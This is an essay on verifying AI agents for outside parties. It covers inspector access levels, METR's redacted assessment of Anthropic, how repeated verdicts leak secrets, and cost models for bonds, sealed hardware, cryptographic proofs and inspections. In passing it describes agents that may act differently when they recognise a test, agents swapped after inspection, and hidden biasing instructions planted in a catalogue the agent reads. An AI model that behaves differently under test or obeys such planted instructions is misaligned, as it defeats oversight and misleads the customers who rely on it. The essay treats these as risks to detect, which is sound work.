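*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. The paper, written for the British defence and security think tank RUSI, draws on the views of 39 experts.

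| Level | What the inspector gets | What this would mean for the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Requests and answers only | The inspector can bargain with the agent and see whether it pays |
| Grey-box | A limited view of the internals, such as the scores a model gives to possible next words | The inspector may be able to see how close the agent came to backing out |
| White-box | Weights, architecture, training data and development documents | The inspector can study how the model came to behave as it does |

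Deeper access doesn't always put a particular secret at greater risk. An inspector with only black-box access can find the ceiling by making offers until the agent refuses. White-box access to a rented model would expose the provider's secrets but not the ceiling, which is stored in a different program. The company should therefore work out which kind of access would reveal each of its secrets.

These levels describe a model, but an agent has other parts. An inspector checking whether the purchasing agent pays its debts would learn more from the payment records and the harness than from the weights. The company could give the inspector those records with the suppliers' names removed and withhold the weights.

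Hurel and colleagues also list seven security risks. Someone might use an inspector's access to steal a model, reconstruct its capabilities, tamper with it, or get around its safeguards. The other three risks are accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that outlasts the inspection. They rate the severity of each risk for each of six types of access, and assign each safeguard to the developer, the evaluator, or both.

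Google supported the project, and the paper covers only the most advanced closed models, so its severity ratings don't apply to a purchasing agent. Its general principles still apply because they come from ordinary computer security. They include limiting access to what people need, sharing as little data as possible, setting an end date, and assuming that someone will eventually break in. The last three risks are probably the most serious for the purchasing company. It can address much of that risk by giving the inspector a separate login that expires on the final day.

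Break-ins at inspectors are a practical concern. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) describes two incidents at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense. In May other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes neither group obtained anything sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

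An inspector can also limit which of its own staff have access. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote about one of its largest investigations without having seen the unredacted report. The ICML 2026 design for sealed hardware would go further by controlling what leaves the machine.

### What METR did at Anthropic

That investigation examined a company's claims about its own research, not one agent, so it isn't a template for testing whether an agent keeps promises. But METR had to publish a verdict on evidence that its owner wanted to keep secret, and it documented how.

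Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had started giving METR access like an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Instead, outside evaluators see this material and publish evidence and conclusions.

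METR published the results on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any speed-up came from AI doing the research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff just over eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, and included around fifteen interviews. That is about 28 weeks of one person's time, far more than a $20,000 purchase could justify.

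METR took no payment. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR relies on donations, though AI companies have given it access and free use of their models. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from METR showing that the evidence included measurements from several stages of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given access to them. Records and interviews suited a question about the pace of research, but they would be much less suitable for a question about an agent's disposition.

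METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny reports these figures:

| Method | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |
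| AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. METR also guesses that AI accounts for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

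Partway through METR's inspection, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety work. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on this, and it told readers that the check had been dropped. An owner that can do this can also drop a question because it is going badly, so the agreement should require the report to name every question the owner withdrew.

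### Who may redact, and what the inspector may say about it

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it meant to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions freely.

METR had secured the right to say whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Among other things, it couldn't discuss key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. These disclosures show readers which conclusions rest on hidden evidence, but don't let them check the conclusions. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on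 its judgement more than would be ideal.

The redactions affect some conclusions far more than others. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold with two conditions: progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must plausibly be the reason (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Readers can follow the AECI analysis that bears on the first condition. But Anthropic removed METR's reasons for thinking that AI explains most of the continuing speed-up, which bear on the second.

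METR worked under different terms earlier in the year. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it study their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed a report that Anthropic had written about its own models.

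| METR publication | What the company could do | What METR told readers |
|---|---|---|
| *Frontier Risk Report* | Redact or anonymise its own information, or leave silently, but not block the report | Apart from the cases it noted, no redacted information was important to the conclusions |
| October review | Veto the review or redact any part of it | Anthropic redacted nothing |
| November assessment | Redact any non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the most informative evidence |

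Anthropic had the most power over the October review and redacted nothing. But Jurkovic and colleagues had worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, so they had far fewer secrets to reveal than the November team, which saw much more. It is more useful to know what the inspector saw and whether the verdict depends on the missing parts than to count redactions, which is a poor guide to how open a company has been.

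The reassuring statement in the *Frontier Risk Report* is narrower than it seems. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some interesting supporting details were redacted without a note. A participant could also have left without anyone outside knowing. The purchasing company would gain a similar advantage if it could hire five inspectors and publish only the report it liked. The agreement should therefore require the inspector to announce each inspection when it begins and again when it ends, even if no verdict follows.

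METR says it accepted these terms because it depends on good relations with the companies, and that this affected how hard it pushed back on redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. In the November assessment, it added that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. An inspector that accepts no fee can therefore still have a reason to be lenient.

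For the purchasing agent, the company should be able to remove facts from the report but not change the verdict or the list of removals. If it insists on removing a fact the verdict depends on, the inspector should say so. Suppliers can then decide how much to trust the inspector's word on that point.

Even a note about a redaction can reveal part of the secret. Mowshowitz reads METR's statement as a sign that the hidden case for acceleration is stronger than the published one. Similarly, suppliers who read "we removed a passage about the price limit" would learn that the agent has one. An inspector can avoid this by using the same headings in every report and always writing "withheld" under the one for commercial limits, whether or not the agent has any.

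### What an inspector adds to the owner's own account

Anthropic had already published its own view of the speed-up in an August 2026 risk report, and it gave METR a private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI in the public version but put it below a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under two and judged that estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

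METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The gap between 1.97 and 2 is trivial beside METR's own range of 1.3 to 3. The difference in certainty matters more, because the public wording ruled out a speed-up of two or more, which Anthropic privately considered plausible, and Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at two.

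The purchasing company could do the same by telling suppliers that its agent breaks fewer than 2% of its promises, when its own estimate is 1.97% and might easily be too low. An inspector can catch this with little effort by asking for the internal document behind each public claim and comparing the two.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic's main conclusion that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low. METR also considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

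An inspector can also find that the evidence doesn't support a claim. METR (2026) reviewed the corresponding section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the argument relied on a survey about the use of models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

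Readers have a similar problem with METR, since they can't tell from a bare verdict whether it investigated well. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that inspectors should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outsiders would still have to trust that an inspector isn't lying, but they could form their own view on difficult judgement calls. Companies would also find it harder to get away with hiring an overly friendly inspector.

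Cotra writes about the risk of losing control of advanced AI, where companies' claims are often too vague to verify and nobody has settled how to measure the danger. Publishing evidence is especially valuable there because other scientists need it to work out what the tests should be. The supplier's question about the purchasing agent is much narrower, so a published test procedure and pass mark would let outsiders judge most of the inspector's work without seeing the logs.

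When the evidence has to stay secret, a second inspector can repeat the analysis. The first inspector would publish a fingerprint of its files and leave the encrypted files with the company. If a supplier later disputed the verdict, the second inspector could confirm that the files matched the fingerprint, rerun the tests and report only whether it agreed. A second inspection would expose the secret to one more party, so it makes sense only for disputes and occasional spot checks. For the November assessment, Mowshowitz instead wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full version.

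### How a series of verdicts reveals the ceiling

A company can redact a single report with care and still lose its secret over several. Suppose the ceiling is one of 1,024 possible prices, from $10,000 to $20,230 in steps of $10. A supplier that can put any yes-or-no question to the inspector needs only ten answers to find it:

| Is the ceiling at least... | Answer | Prices still possible |
|---|---|---|
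| $15,120 | Yes | 512 |
| $17,680 | Yes | 256 |
| $18,960 | Yes | 128 |
| $19,600 | Yes | 64 |
| $19,920 | Yes | 32 |
| $20,080 | No | 16 |
| $20,000 | Yes | 8 |
| $20,040 | No | 4 |
| $20,020 | No | 2 |
| $20,010 | No | 1 |

The only price left is $20,000. No inspector would knowingly answer such questions, but a supplier can disguise them. It could ask whether the agent keeps its promises on orders of $18,960. If the inspector replies that the agent makes no promises at that price, the supplier learns that the ceiling is lower.

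More detailed verdicts leak faster. If each report has *g* possible grades, then *k* reports have gᵏ possible combinations. For a supplier that designs the questions to find one of *N* possible ceilings with certainty, it needs

> **gᵏ ≥ N**

If there are 1,024 possible ceilings, a supplier needs ten rounds of pass-or-fail reports to find the secret one. It needs five rounds if the reports use four grades, and could need only two if they give a percentage score. Coarse grades therefore slow the leak, but they don't stop a supplier that can keep requesting reports.

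Limiting the number of questions helps less than it seems to, because the first answers are the most valuable. After three answers, the supplier in the example knows the ceiling is at least $18,960. If it demands that price, the agent will accept, and the supplier will take $4,960 of the $6,000 the two sides are dividing. To prevent this, the company would have to cut the limit to one or two questions, and even those answers would reveal something about the ceiling.

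The limit must also apply to the agent as a whole. If each supplier could ask one question, ten suppliers could find the ceiling by sharing their answers. Giving some wrong answers on purpose would not help much either. If the inspector answered wrongly at random a quarter of the time, a supplier could ask the same question 25 times, take the majority answer, and be right 99.7% of the time. The inspector could prevent this by storing its first answer and repeating it, but then honest suppliers would get a wrong verdict a quarter of the time and could not correct it by asking again.

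Fixed questions work better, because if the inspector asks the same questions about every agent and gives everyone the same answers, a hundred suppliers together learn no more than one. The answers also shouldn't depend on the secret. If the inspector always tests with invented ceilings, suppliers learn nothing about the real ceiling from monthly verdicts on whether the agent keeps its promises, however many they collect.

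A verdict that depends on the secret leaks more information whenever it changes. Suppose the report states each month whether the agent has authority for an $18,000 order. If the answer changes from "yes" in March to "no" in April, suppliers learn that the company has cut its ceiling from at least $18,000 to less than that. From the April report alone, they would learn only that the ceiling is below $18,000.

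Refusals can be just as revealing as answers. If an inspector answers price questions only when the answer would not hurt the company, readers can infer from a refusal that the answer would hurt it. The inspector should decide which kinds of question to refuse before it looks at the agent.

The date of an inspection can also leak information, since an unscheduled one mid-quarter suggests that the company has just changed its agent, and a supplier might guess why. A fixed schedule hides this, but a serious change shouldn't have to wait long for the next date. The company could schedule an inspection every month and inspect any changes then.

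### Tie the verdict to the agent that runs afterwards

A company could pass an inspection with a careful model and replace it with a cheaper one the same evening. The inspected model can also differ from the released one without any dishonesty. Hurel and colleagues note that pre-release evaluators typically test development checkpoints, which are versions saved while the developer is still working on the model. The version that customers receive may behave differently.

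The verdict should therefore include a fingerprint of the inspected agent's model, harness, prompt and tools, but not of the separate program that holds the ceiling. Otherwise the company would need a new inspection for every purchase, and suppliers could see each time it changed its ceiling. The inspector should still read that program's code once, to make sure the company can change only a number in it.

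A fingerprint is useful to suppliers only if they can compare it with the agent that is running. Sealed hardware can attach the fingerprint to each message, while a proof of inference such as FlashProve's can confirm only the model. Both methods need the provider's cooperation if the company rents its model.

If neither is available, the inspector can make unannounced checks by posing as an ordinary supplier. These checks protect reasonably well against a lasting swap of the agent, but poorly against a swap for one valuable order. Suppose one deal in 20 is a check, and a check always exposes a swapped agent. A company that uses the wrong agent for 30 deals then has a 79% chance of being caught (1 − 0.95³⁰), but one that does so for a single deal has only a 5% chance. To cancel out a $1,500 gain from cheating once, the company would have to post a $30,000 bond, which is more than the hardware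 costs.

The agent's memory is harder to keep fixed, because it changes with every deal. The company could restore the inspected memory before each negotiation, so that every supplier deals with the same agent, but it would lose whatever the agent had learned since the inspection, such as which suppliers deliver late. A less restrictive rule would let the memory grow for a fixed number of deals, say 50, before the inspector has to test the agent again.

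An agent may also behave differently when it recognises a test, in which case even an unchanged agent could fall short of its verdict.

Verdicts about whole companies also go out of date. METR published its view of Anthropic's July 15 models on November 5, about 16 weeks later. If Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, those 16 weeks brought as much progress as 32 weeks at the old rate. METR designed the *Frontier Risk Report* to be repeated periodically rather than at each public release, which makes sense when companies use new models internally before releasing them.

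Every verdict on an agent should likewise have an expiry date and a list of the changes that cancel it early. A new model, a new tool or an edited prompt would cancel the purchasing agent's verdict, but a new ceiling would not. The inspector can keep a public list of verdicts that still hold, for the supplier to check before setting the stock aside. When the inspector removes a verdict from the list, it should give no reason, because a reason such as "the company has replaced its pricing model" would be useful to a supplier about to make an offer.

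## Choose a route: three agents worked through with numbers

An owner should choose the route with the lowest total of three costs: the expected loss from disclosing secrets, the cost of running the proof, and the expected loss from relying on an untrustworthy agent.

> **Total cost = L + R + (b × m × H)**

L is the expected disclosure loss, and R is the running cost, including setup. In the last term, b is the chance that the agent is untrustworthy, m is the chance that the route fails to reveal this, and H is the harm that follows.

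The owner pays the first two costs and the counterparty usually bears the third, but adding all three makes sense because a supplier that expects to lose $250 by trusting an agent will ask for about $250 more or refuse the deal. An owner who ignores that loss will pick a cheap route that doesn't persuade the supplier.

Offering no proof is also an option. It costs nothing to run, but m is then 1. A more expensive route is worth using only if the counterparty won't deal without it and the deal is worth more than the route costs.

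### Current prices

Computing is now cheap enough that its price rarely decides which route to choose. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the rental price on November 28 at $2.95 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip and $9.52 for the newer B200. The H100 figure varies with the measure used. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of actual rentals stood at $2.74, while the median advertised rate was $3.53.

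Sealed hardware runs slower than ordinary hardware. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) reports a 4 to 8% loss of throughput, the amount of work done per hour, on H100s. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that individual requests took roughly 21 to 30% longer, depending on the model. Attestation seems to add no further slowdown, at least in the tests that *EnclaveX* (2026) reports for one system on an H200 chip.

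How much speed sealing takes away depends heavily on the software. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a loss of 1 to 3% on well-configured B200s, but 30 to 40% with standard software. Such software can send the chip many small instructions, and the sealed mode adds about 12 microseconds to each. In a test with 181 instructions per step, sealing made each step take 2.41 times as long. Bundling the instructions reduced that to 1.04 times. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential-computing company, and they measured only speed, not whether the seal holds.

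The closest established comparison for an inspector's fee is probably the price of a SOC 2 audit, in which an accountant examines a company's security controls. *How Much Does a SOC 2 Audit Cost?* (Mallette, 2026) gives a typical range of $10,000 to over $100,000. *SOC 2 Audit Cost* (Gupta, 2026) puts the full cost of most first reports at $30,000 to $150,000, including preparation, software and the company's own staff. The auditor's fee is usually the smallest part of that total. An agent inspection could well cost more, because inspectors would have to design many of the tests themselves.

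These prices, slowdowns and audit costs are real, as are the proof times for Anthropic's FlashProve. Each of the three cases also uses some guessed numbers.

### A purchasing agent with a secret ceiling

The company must show a supplier that its agent honours the offers it accepts. The price ceiling, the $2,500 that a broken promise costs the supplier, and the disclosure losses all carry over from the earlier example. The other assumptions are:

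- Without any safeguard, the agent breaks 10% of its promises: 8% because the company finds a better price and 2% by mistake.
- Seeing the prompt, with the ceiling moved out, lowers the supplier's estimate from 10% to 8%.
- After a test in sealed hardware, the rate among agents that pass is 3%. After an inspection, which also lets the company fix faults, it is 1%.
- A neutral party charges $50 to hold a bond.
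- Adapting FlashProve to keep the prompt private costs $50,000.
- Setting up the sealed test takes 20 hours of staff time at $150 an hour, and running it takes four hours on an H100.
- The inspection costs $30,000, the bottom of Gupta's range.

| Route | Disclosure loss | Running cost | Misplaced trust | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No proof | $0 | $0 | $250 | $250 |
| Show the prompt without the ceiling | $50 | $0 | $200 | $250 |
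| Post a $2,500 bond | $0 | $55 | $50 | **$105** |
| Cryptographic proof | $0 | $50,000 | $250 | $50,250 |
| Sealed hardware | $18 | $3,015 | $75 | $3,108 |
| Outside inspector | $0 | $30,000 | $25 | $30,025 |

The bond is the best route here because it makes deliberate breaches unprofitable. The company would save $1,500 by backing out but forfeit an expected $2,250, so those breaches stop. Mistakes continue and cost $50 a deal on average. The company pays about $45 of that through the bond, and the supplier bears the rest because it can't always prove its case.

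Staff time makes sealed hardware too expensive, since $3,108 is more than the company's $3,000 share of the gains from the deal. The chip costs only about $12 to rent for four hours, and even a 30% slowdown would add less than $4. The cryptographic proof costs far more and shows only which model made the promise, so the supplier's risk stays at $250.

The answer changes if the company makes 1,000 similar deals with different suppliers. Bonds would cost $105,000. An inspector would cost $55,000, made up of a one-time $30,000 and $25 a deal for the remaining mistakes. The inspector becomes cheaper after 375 deals. The setup cost of sealed tests can't be spread across deals in the same way if every supplier brings its own tests and has to check the inspecting program. Even if each setup cost a tenth of the original, 1,000 of them would cost about $300,000.

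The inspector's advantage shrinks if the company keeps changing the agent. Five repeat inspections at $10,000 each, the bottom of Mallette's range, would use up the $50,000 saving. A company that replaces its model every month should probably stick with bonds, provided it can afford the deposits. Those would tie up $2.5 million if all 1,000 deals were open at once.

### A payment agent with published code

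A company publishes its payment agent's code, prompt and model weights. The model is about the size of Llama 4 Maverick, the model used to test FlashProve. The company's bank has reviewed the release and is happy with it, but still needs to know that this version, not an altered one, is requesting the payments.

Assume that the agent requests 10 million payments a year, each within FlashProve's 1,024-token limit. Assume also a 2% chance each year that someone runs an altered version and steals $5 million, and that half of that risk comes from the company itself. Publishing the code doesn't reduce the risk, so the expected loss is $100,000 a year.

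The remaining assumptions are about the routes. Sealed hardware misses 5% of swaps, while a cryptographic proof or a rerun by the bank misses 1%. An inspector who visits once a year misses 75%. Each technical route takes 100 hours of staff time a year at $150 an hour. A $5 million bond costs 10% a year and deters the company but nobody else.

| Route | Disclosure loss | Running cost | Misplaced trust | Total per year |
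|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the code and stop there | $0 | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Let the bank rerun every request | $0 | $41,000 | $1,000 | $42,000 |
| Post a $5 million bond | $0 | $500,000 | $50,000 | $550,000 |
| Cryptographic proof | $0 | $91,000 | $1,000 | $92,000 |
| Sealed hardware | $0 | $20,000 | $5,000 | **$25,000** |
| Outside inspector | $0 | $30,000 | $75,000 | $105,000 |

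With sealed hardware, the bank accepts only requests that carry an attestation for the released version. Suppose the agent runs on four B200s that the company keeps busy with other work. Renting them costs about $334,000 a year on any route. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of about 1.5% for a 229-billion-parameter model on four B200s, and a loss of that size would cost this company $5,000. Staff time makes up the other $15,000.

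If a careless setup caused a 30% slowdown, sealing would cost $100,000 a year in lost computing, and the bank would do better to rerun the requests itself instead.

The 5% miss rate is harder to defend. According to noze, Nvidia excludes sophisticated physical attacks from its H100 protection, and $5 million is a good reason to attempt one. But sealed hardware would still be the cheapest route as long as it missed fewer than 22% of swaps.

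Rerunning is possible here only because everything is public. Pogorelec notes that FlashProve streams a model through a single chip one layer at a time, and the bank could rerun requests in a similar way. To check payments before releasing them, the bank would need to keep an H100 ready all year for $26,000. If the payments could wait overnight, a short nightly rental would be enough, and rerunning would probably be a better choice than sealed hardware.

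Proofs are expensive because there are so many payments. FlashProve takes 223 seconds to prove 24 requests, so 10 million would need about 25,800 hours on an H100, or $76,000. Depending on the rental index, this cost ranges from about $71,000 to $91,000. At the higher figure, proving every payment would cost more than publishing the code alone, but sealed hardware would still be the cheapest route. The bank could ask for proofs of only the largest tenth of payments. If those carried 90% of the risk, the total would fall from $92,000 to about $33,500, which is still more than sealed hardware costs.

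If proofs needed a tenth of the computing, the answer would change. Proving every payment would then cost $7,600, for a total of $23,600. To break even, the computing would have to fall by a factor of about 8.5. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes real-time proofs for the most advanced models as increasingly plausible in the coming years, so this could happen fairly soon. Rising GPU rental prices could offset some of the progress, though. One-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*.

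### An agent built on a valuable closed model

A software maker sells an agent that recommends business software to 1,000 companies. Customers worry that a hidden instruction makes it favour the maker's own products. The maker could have put the instruction in the prompt or trained the preference into the weights, where nobody can read it.

Assume a 10% chance that the agent has such a bias, which would cost each customer $10,000 a year. The expected loss without any proof is then $1 million. Assume also that the weights are worth $10 million and that the maker would gain $5 million a year from the bias, with a 10% chance of getting caught.

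| Route | Assumed share of hidden biases caught | Assumed chance of losing the weights | Assumed running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic proof | 20% | 0% | $100,000 |
| Sealed hardware in the maker's building | 50% | 0.1% | $150,000 |
| Outside inspector with access to the weights | 80% | 1% | $150,000 |

The inspector's running cost is the top of Gupta's range. It also looks reasonable compared with METR's assessment of Anthropic, which took 28 weeks of one person's time, or $168,000 at $150 an hour. The catch rates are the least well-supported numbers here. For customers who see the weights, the calculation uses the same 80% catch rate as for the inspector and the earlier 2% chance of a leak per customer.

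| Route | Disclosure loss | Running cost | Misplaced trust | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No proof | $0 | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Show every customer the weights | $10 million | $0 | $200,000 | $10.2 million |
| Post a $50 million bond | $0 | $5 million | $0 | $5 million |
| Cryptographic proof | $0 | $100,000 | $800,000 | $900,000 |
| Sealed hardware | $10,000 | $150,000 | $500,000 | $660,000 |
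| Outside inspector | $100,000 | $150,000 | $200,000 | **$450,000** |

With 1,000 customers, a leak is practically certain. Customers would rarely be able to prove favouritism, so the bond has to be ten times the maker's gain. At 10% a year, a bond that size costs more than the bias would. A cryptographic proof could show that the committed prompt never names the maker's products, but it couldn't rule out an indirect instruction, such as one to prefer suppliers founded in a certain year, or a preference in the weights.

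An inspector can test for the bias directly by giving the agent descriptions of two identical products, with the maker's name placed on one at random. A fair agent should choose the maker's product about half the time. The chance that it would do so at least 550 times in 1,000 trials is less than one in a thousand. The chance that it would do so at least 55 times in 100 is about 18%, so a test that short would often miss a bias of that size.

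Customers could run this test without an inspector, but they might miss an agent that favours its maker only on orders above $1 million, or only for customers in one industry. An inspector who reads the prompt and the training records has a better idea of where to look, which is why the assumed catch rate is high. If the inspector caught fewer than 59% of hidden biases, sealed hardware would be cheaper.

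The sealed route does worse partly because the machine is kept in the maker's building. This protects the weights, but the maker could tamper with the hardware and forge a clean verdict.

The inspector is a bad choice when the weights are more valuable. If they were worth $100 million, a 1% risk of a leak would cost $1 million, bringing the inspector's total to $1.35 million, more than the cost of offering no proof. Sealed hardware would be the cheapest option at $750,000. It becomes cheaper than the inspector once the weights are worth more than about $33 million.

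If the weights are worth $1 billion, even the sealed route's 0.1% risk has an expected cost of $1 million. The maker could instead hire an inspector who reads the prompt and tests the agent but never touches the weights. If this inspector caught 35% of hidden biases for the same $150,000, the total expected cost would be $800,000, regardless of the weights' value. Customers would get a weaker assurance and should expect the maker to tell them so.

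### Inspect once, then keep proving that it is the same agent

An inspector's verdict covers only the version under inspection, while proofs and attestations can identify an agent without showing whether it deserves trust. An owner can combine them:

1. The owner commits to the weights, prompt, harness and tools, and publishes their fingerprint.
2. The inspector confirms that the files it tests match the fingerprint, so the owner can't submit a showpiece.
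3. The inspector publishes the verdict with the fingerprint and an expiry date.
4. The owner runs the agent in sealed hardware, which attaches an attestation to every answer. Or customers pick answers at random and ask for cryptographic proofs.
5. The customer's software compares the fingerprints and checks that the verdict is still valid. If either check fails, it rejects the answer.

If there is a 5% chance that the software maker passes the inspection and later switches to a biased version, on average halfway through the year, the expected loss rises by $250,000 and the inspector's total rises to $700,000. Attestation costs $20,000 a year if the maker uses the same kind of machine as the payment company. If attestation catches 95% of swaps, the remaining expected loss is $12,500. Inspection and attestation together cost about $482,500, which saves more than $217,000.

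Random proofs could also work well here, because the harm from a biased adviser is spread over many answers. Checking 300 answers a month would give a 95% chance of catching a maker that swaps 1% of its answers. At FlashProve's speed for a single request, a year of these checks would use 58 hours on an H100 and cost $171. Nearly all the expense is the assumed $100,000 for adapting the proofs to a closed model with a private prompt. So attestation is cheaper for now, but this could change once a proof system handles private prompts without custom work.

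The purchasing company with 1,000 suppliers also needs continuing proof, because its suppliers have to know they are dealing with the inspected agent. Attestation costs another $20,000, which raises the company's total from $55,000 to $75,000 and its break-even point from 375 deals to 625. The total is still less than the $105,000 that bonds would cost.

Continuing proof can't correct a bad inspection. If the inspector missed the bias, every attestation will only confirm that the same biased agent is running. The maker could also leave the agent unchanged and put the biasing instruction in a product catalogue that the agent reads each day. The fingerprint covers the program that fetches the catalogue but not the catalogue's text, which can change daily. The inspector should therefore test whether the agent obeys instructions hidden in a catalogue, or require a catalogue from a neutral source.

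Frequent updates are the main practical difficulty. The first inspection costs the maker $250,000, including the risk to its weights. If each later inspection costs $200,000, including a $100,000 fee and the same risk, four in a year would cost $850,000, but the inspector's work saves customers only $800,000. For small updates, the inspector could repeat the product tests without access to the weights and do a full inspection only for a new model.
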